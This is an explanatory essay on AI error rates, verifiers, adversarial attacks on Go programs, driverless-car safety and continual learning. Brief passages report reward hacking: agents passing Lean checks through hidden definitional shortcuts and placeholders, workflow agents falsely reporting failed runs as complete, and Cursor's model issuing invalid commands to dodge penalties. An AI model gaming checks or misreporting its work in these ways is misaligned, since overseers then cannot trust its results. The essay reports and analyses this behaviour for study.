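Voting works best when wrong answers differ from one another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen models on and off without changing anything else. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the smaller model to the same problem matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning makes mistakes harder to outvote, but it also makes them less common. Across five benchmarks, it cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts succeeded from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting over eight attempts removed about a quarter of the errors on the mathematics problems with or without reasoning.

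Combining models from different companies removes fewer errors when the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

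Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)·φ)

Nine models (n = 9) from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.39, which makes their nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with equally correlated errors could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

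This test probably exaggerates the problem. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the truth and deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the "errors" are defensible readings. But the pattern also appears in questions with clearer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

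Panels of AI judges sometimes outperform their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, tested a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. The gain came from a few judges that made different kinds of mistakes, and giving the same model a new prompt added little.

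Even a perfect way of choosing among models' answers can't help when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them, so no vote among those models could exceed 94.8% on that set. With only 17 such problems, the estimated rate of joint failure is rough, with a 95% interval of 3 to 8%. The rate also applies only to those 67 models, and a better model would lower it.

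Using more varied models may do less than using better ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that happens at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

In one of the researchers' comparisons, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, both accept 9.8% of the claims when the correlation is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. If both models halve their error rates and the correlation stays at 0.36, the share of false claims that both accept falls to 4.2%. In the experiment itself, pairing models from different families made almost no difference to shared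 errors, and with one way of reading the models' internal activity it made them slightly more common.

### Checking against something other than the model

A verifier removes the requirement that the right answer be the most common one. If a model finds a valid proof once in a thousand attempts and a program reliably rejects the other 999, the model only needs enough attempts. The checking must be very strict, however. If the verifier wrongly accepts a share f of bad answers, then the share of accepted answers that are right is

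p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

If only one in a thousand of a model's answers is right, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 0.1% of the wrong ones will produce a set of accepted answers that is about half right. If the verifier accepts 1% of the wrong ones, only about 9% of the accepted answers will be right.

Proof assistants come closest to a perfect verifier. In Lean, the best known of them, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In October the company Axiom Math announced a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups,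 in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and Axiom Math's agents took 24 days to produce the checked version. Their work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

These projects are strong evidence that a reliable system can be built on an unreliable model. The agents could make any number of false starts, because the checker would reject an invalid step. Without the checker, even a small error rate would likely ruin a proof thousands of steps long.

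But the checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not be what anyone meant. Suppose somebody formalises Fermat's Last Theorem and mistypes the condition on the exponent n, so that n must be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No number satisfies that condition, so the statement is true and easy to prove, but worthless. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a real case in the theory of gases, where Lean accepted a statement about a class of functions and a human reviewer noticed that the class contained only the zero function.

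Models also exploit such gaps. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a group of agents in which 34 of 71 accepted proofs relied on a shortcut hidden in a definition. In another study, auditors rejected 19 of 44 proofs for using a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Lean can list every assumption in a proof, which exposes the placeholder, but a misleading definition doesn't appear in the list.

Someone therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but the classification of finite simple groups takes longer to state because it requires defining 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones.

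Few other fields have a checker this strict. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, which is one reason code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet could pass a project's tests and still not be ready to use.

### Can a model check its own work?

Without an independent checker, asking a model to review its own answers can make them less accurate. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-4 on a set of school mathematics problems. The model solved 95.5% at first, 91.5% after reviewing and revising its answers once, and 89.0% after a second round, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Some earlier studies that reported gains from self-correction had used the known answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which in effect gave it a perfect checker.

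Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that they used reinforcement learning to train a Gemini model to improve on its first attempt when it tried a problem again. On a set of harder mathematics problems, the model's second attempt was 11 points worse than its first before the training and 4 points better afterwards. Reasoning models now routinely detect and correct mistakes as they work, so the 2023 result no longer describes leading models on problems of this kind.

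Self-review remains weak where the model doesn't know what a mistake looks like. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models judged the steps of mathematical solutions, including solutions that the researchers had altered. A majority vote over repeated judgements lowered one model's score on altered solutions from 76% to 32%, because the vote reinforced a wrong rule that the model applied consistently. Voting helped another model after training had taught it a better rule.

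Automated reviewers do better with evidence from outside the model. Among the 2026 studies that Gusev and Bernal Neira survey, automated reviewers that could read the programs' logs caught nearly all the failures that researchers had planted in experiments. Reviewers caught fewer mismatches between a paper's text and its code. Agents reviewing student projects reliably found technical faults but missed problems of interpretation. In a test of ten models on scientific workflows, three-quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

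People aren't very good at finding errors either. In controlled trials, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript. A model that found half of them would be a better reviewer, but it could not replace a verifier.

### Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Some errors have survived determined attempts to remove them, even in systems far better than any person, such as KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained solely to beat KataGo. The attacker forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, then encircles the surrounding stones in turn. KataGo has many chances to save those stones but doesn't detect the danger. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack wins more than 97%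 of games.

The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned its method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo remained vulnerable even when it could examine up to ten million positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to remove the weakness. They considered Go a favourable case because the rules allow few moves, the programs are already highly skilled, and people can teach a novice to avoid the trap. They tested each defence by training a new attacker against the defended program.

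In the first defence, KataGo's developer added positions from the attack to the program's training games, and KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But a new attacker that used a slightly different ring of stones won 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker and the defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers in most games, but the final attacker still won 42% of games at the same depth of search, with about a quarter as much computing used for its training as for the defender's. They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board through local patterns, with a transformer, the design behind language models. An attacker beat that program in 78%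 of games.

The defences generally made attacks take more computing to find. They also worked better when the defender searched more. A separate attacker won 81% of games against the final defender when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the defender examined 4,096. However, the defences did not generalise well. A person would see all the rings of stones as the same trick, but the program seemed to learn each variant separately. The arms race also produced too few variants to learn from, because training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders.

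A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports a more hopeful result from a less demanding test. The researchers combined both types of network and tested the resulting program on 24 recorded games from the original attack. The attack's success rate fell from 70% to 24%. However, they did not train a new attacker against their program, and KataGo had also looked safe until someone trained an attacker against it.

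The Go results are therefore evidence about opponents who search for weaknesses, since defending KataGo against a fixed attack was easy. They apply to a company whose chatbot faces fraudsters, but mostly not to one that uses the same model to sort its own invoices.

### Driverless cars

Engineers have greatly reduced errors in driverless cars, which other road users rarely try to make crash. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. In a 2025 paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, analysed the first 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a driver. The cars had 79% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer with a suspected serious injury. In Waymo's published data to June 2025, which cover 96 million miles, the reductions were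 80% and 91%.

The comparison group is human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The human rates come from police reports, adjusted for unreported injuries. This is much fairer than using a national average, but the group still includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the figures don't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car. To address part of this problem, a study with the insurer Swiss Re also compared Waymo with recent human-driven models that have modern safety features. Waymo had about 90% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

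Road deaths are too rare to compare death rates with this little data. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 240 million miles before we could be 95% confident that its rate was lower.

Waymo achieved these results only in areas it had mapped in detail, and the comparison left out motorways. The cars' design combines most of the methods in this section. Cameras, radar and laser sensors work on different physical principles, so they are less likely to fail together than nine language models with similar training. When its software has low confidence, a car can slow down, stop or contact remote staff for advice, which amounts to abstaining. Engineers can also replay a recorded mistake in simulation and test a correction before releasing it.

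Even so, some errors proved hard to correct. In autumn 2025, Austin's school district reported about 20 occasions when Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, several of them after a software update meant to prevent it. That December, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. The cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request for confirmation. This works well when requests come one at a time, but the power cut produced so many at once that some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

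### What makes a class of errors removable

A model writing a legal brief may cite a case that doesn't exist. A program can look up every citation in a court database before anyone files the brief. The same check works for every invented case, so a law firm can make this error about as rare as it likes. The model may also cite a real case that doesn't support the argument. This error is harder to remove because no database lists what each ruling implies for a new dispute, a second model may misread the ruling in the same way, and correcting one misreading does little to prevent the next.

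An error can be removed, then, when something that doesn't share the model's blind spots can detect it before it does harm, and one remedy covers the whole class of similar errors. The Go programs' losses were easy to detect, but each remedy covered only the variants in the training games.

The limit on where these methods work can move. Mathematicians had no practical way to check a 15,000-page proof by computer until models could translate it into code. If someone finds a similarly strict check for other work, a model that is usually wrong may be good enough, provided that extra attempts take little time or money and the failed ones do no damage.

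## Can a system learn from its mistakes after release?

A language model's parameters don't change while people use it, so an agent that issues a wrong refund today is just as likely to make the same mistake tomorrow. Companies update their models in separate phases and test them before each release, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Human workers learn from their mistakes as they go. Researchers call the equivalent ability in AI continual learning, which means that a system improves through experience without losing what it already knew.

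### The saxophone argument

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, argued that this difference severely limits what AI can do at work. He said he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them "5/10" at these jobs, and they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

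Patel compared prompting a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played, reads the notes and tries the same piece. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because a model that can't build up knowledge of a job can't replace the person doing it.

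According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximate picture of it. Willison, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes Karpathy's view that an agent should be like an employee or intern, and that current agents can't do that work.

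*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) notes that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments for skills such as using Excel. A model that learned like a person wouldn't need these environments, so the spending suggests that the models of 2025 were poor learners. This evidence is indirect and inconclusive. A company would probably teach common skills before release even if its models learned well, since one round of training serves every user.

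Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that the difference between how people and AI systems learn is one of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. AI systems are worse at judging their own results and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that learning was not the bottleneck for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, agents still did worse at programming than people who had three hours for the task, usually because the agents were confused rather than inexperienced.

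### Why companies don't simply keep training

New training can overwrite old knowledge, a problem that researchers have known about since 1989 and call catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a model with two parameters, a and b, that answers a·x + b·y for the input (x, y). Suppose the model has learned to answer 2 for (1, 1), with a and b both equal to 1. Training it only on a new example, in which the right answer for (1, 0) is 3, raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged, because b is multiplied by 0. The model now gets the new example right but answers 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

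The values a = 3 and b = −1 fit both examples, and training that alternates between the examples finds those values. Mixing old examples into new training this way is called replay. Replay can't help when a model has too little capacity. For example, if a third example conflicts with the first two, no pair of values fits all three.

Replay also requires the company to keep its old data. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at Bosch where storing all of it was often impractical. The data covered 25 product configurations over five years, and a model that predicts maintenance needs had to learn each new configuration without getting worse at the earlier ones. Methods designed to limit forgetting reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Continual training can therefore work well on a narrow task, but a general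 chatbot has far more abilities that further training could damage.

User feedback is also hard to learn from, because most users never say whether an answer was right, and their reactions are noisy. Suppose users keep 80% of a model's code edits, and an update raises that to 82%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 6,000 edits from each version. A company with millions of users can collect those quickly, but one programmer who accepts or rejects 50 edits a day would need about eight months to get through all 12,000.

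Training a shared model on every user's feedback creates its own problems. If one firm wants long explanations and another wants none, training on both firms' reactions gives neither what it wants. Training on one firm's documents could also expose those documents to its competitors. The developer could give each customer a small set of extra parameters, but it would then have to test every customer's version separately.

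### Learning through notes

The simplest way around these problems is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and give it a record of its experience. An agent can keep the full history of its earlier work in its prompt, or write notes for later sessions.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested both approaches in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, in which some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that learns these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran each system with and without memory and calculated

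gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the gap to a perfect score that memory closes, so a system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25%. The best result was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the prompt. With GPT-5.4, full history gave a gain of 20.1%, while two memory systems that condensed experience into notes gave 7.8% and 8.6%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but a third memory system, Mem0, matched the gain from full history with GPT-5.4.

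Notes fail when they leave out evidence that later turns out to matter. In a game where players combine ingredients to make gems, one agent tried a single combination that failed, then wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. Repeatedly rewriting notes can also hurt performance. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which a model kept condensing its memory. The memory helped at first, but eventually the model did worse than it would have with no memory.

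Leading companies now sell this kind of learning. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and reorganises the agent's notes. Harvey, which makes legal software, reported that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold in its tests. Anthropic doesn't give the rates themselves, so the rise could have been from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%.

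A later Dwarkesh Podcast essay raises the possibility that better use of long prompts might make parameter updates unnecessary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that notes and long prompts will become quite useful substitutes for these updates during 2026 and 2027.

### Changing the parameters

Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. In each cycle, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Cursor derives rewards from billions of words and word fragments from real sessions, uses them to update the model, and checks it for new faults before release. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they may add up because Cursor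 can repeat the cycle several times a day.

The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor had been discarding sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It later learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers caught both problems and changed the rewards.

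Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model write its own training material. Their method, SEAL, gives the model a passage and asks it to write out the implications, then trains the model on what it wrote. A second loop of reinforcement learning rewards the material that leads to the best answers afterwards. The researchers tested a model with 7 billion parameters on questions about passages it could no longer see:

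| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0% |

SEAL raised a smaller model's success rate on a set of visual puzzles from 20% to 72.5%. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers chose because the model could solve them with the right training settings.

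SEAL didn't solve forgetting. As the model learned new passages, its accuracy on earlier ones gradually fell. Each trial update also took 30 to 45 seconds, and each passage needed its own questions with known answers. For most purposes, it would be easier to keep the passage and put it in the prompt.

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) tries to reduce forgetting by designing the network so that different parts update at different speeds. Fast parts can absorb recent events while slow parts preserve older knowledge. For example, if each update overwrites a tenth of what a part has stored, a part that updates at every step keeps almost none of its original content after 100 steps, while a part that updates once in that time keeps 90%. The researchers report that Hope, a model built this way, improves continual learning and remains competitive as a general language model. But they regard some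 forgetting as a natural result of limited capacity. Sutton, by contrast, calls forgetting "totally curable", though he and a colleague have not yet built the trillion-parameter system they are aiming for.

### How to measure learning on the job

A high score doesn't show that a system learned during a test, because it may have known the answers beforehand. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) therefore invented 20 text games with hidden and often absurd rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and working hard doesn't. Agents played each game five or ten times, and the researchers compared their early and late scores. Between 21 and 30 college students also played each game.

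| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 with no memory of earlier attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

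Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students reached higher peak scores than any AI agent, but they picked those students from more than twenty because of their peak scores. Even the top five students had a lower average peak than the best agents, so the average student must have done worse still. The students did explore more. After a setback, the three best students beat their own record on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents.

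These results count against the claim that models with fixed parameters can't learn from experience. But they don't settle Patel's case, because making ten attempts at a game is very different from working as someone's editor for six months.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests something closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of all assignments and finished 23.3% of the tasks. It did better on the assignments it reached than these figures suggest, because one failure also forfeits every later assignment in the task. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would get almost the same results. Feedback and a second attempt raised the median system's score by 5.3 points, but some of that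 gain may have come from the second attempt alone.

Experience seems to save AI agents time more reliably than it improves their final results. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. Agents that kept their earlier work led those that started afresh by 24 points a quarter of the way through, but by only 1.2 points at the deadline. The early lead would still be valuable to a company that pays for computing by the minute.

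Tests of retention measure whether a system can still use old knowledge after its circumstances change. Asawa and colleagues tested this on the first problem after each change, before the agent had received new feedback. GPT-5.4 with full history showed almost no benefit from its earlier experience at that point, so most of its gain came from adapting quickly afterwards.

In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), agents that wrote reusable instructions for themselves kept improving when an outside teacher corrected them, but extra rounds of self-criticism didn't help. This supports Greenblatt's point about self-judgement, and it suggests that an agent working alone may learn much less on the job than one whose manager corrects its work.

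### Does this imply a plateau?

In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that continual learning might be easier than it seemed. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected companies to release partial versions in 2026 and that human-level learning might take another five to ten years. So far, the notes and retraining loops on sale look more like the partial versions Patel expected.

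Even if no model learned after release, AI could keep improving, because companies replace their models every few months. A new model can succeed where its predecessor always failed, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on some of METR's public tasks. Companies can also train the next version on failures that users encounter, as Cursor does. One correction then reaches every copy of the model, whereas an employer has to train each new worker separately.

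New models are also getting better at learning from experience, the ability Patel found lacking. In the Learn2Play games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gained 14.5 points between early and late attempts, and the newer GPT-6 Astra gained 23.8 with the same agent program.

A replacement model doesn't come with knowledge of a particular workplace. Its only information about one editor's taste, for example, comes from notes, which may leave out what matters. This could keep AI out of many jobs even as its benchmark scores continue to rise. It would make AI less useful at any given level of capability without stopping capability from growing.

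Patel doesn't predict a plateau from this argument. In the June 2025 essay he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032, and expected its value to jump when it did, because copies of one model could pool what they learned in different jobs. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that this was more likely to happen around the end of 2028, because AI would by then be speeding up the research. Patel does expect progress to become harder after 2030, but because computing for training can't keep growing more than fourfold a year.

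An AI system's failure to learn during use would cause progress to plateau only if further progress depended on experience that never reaches the developers. The most likely source of such experience is private work that takes months and has no clear measure of success. A firm could test this by giving each new model the same job and the previous model's notes, then checking whether the same mistakes return.
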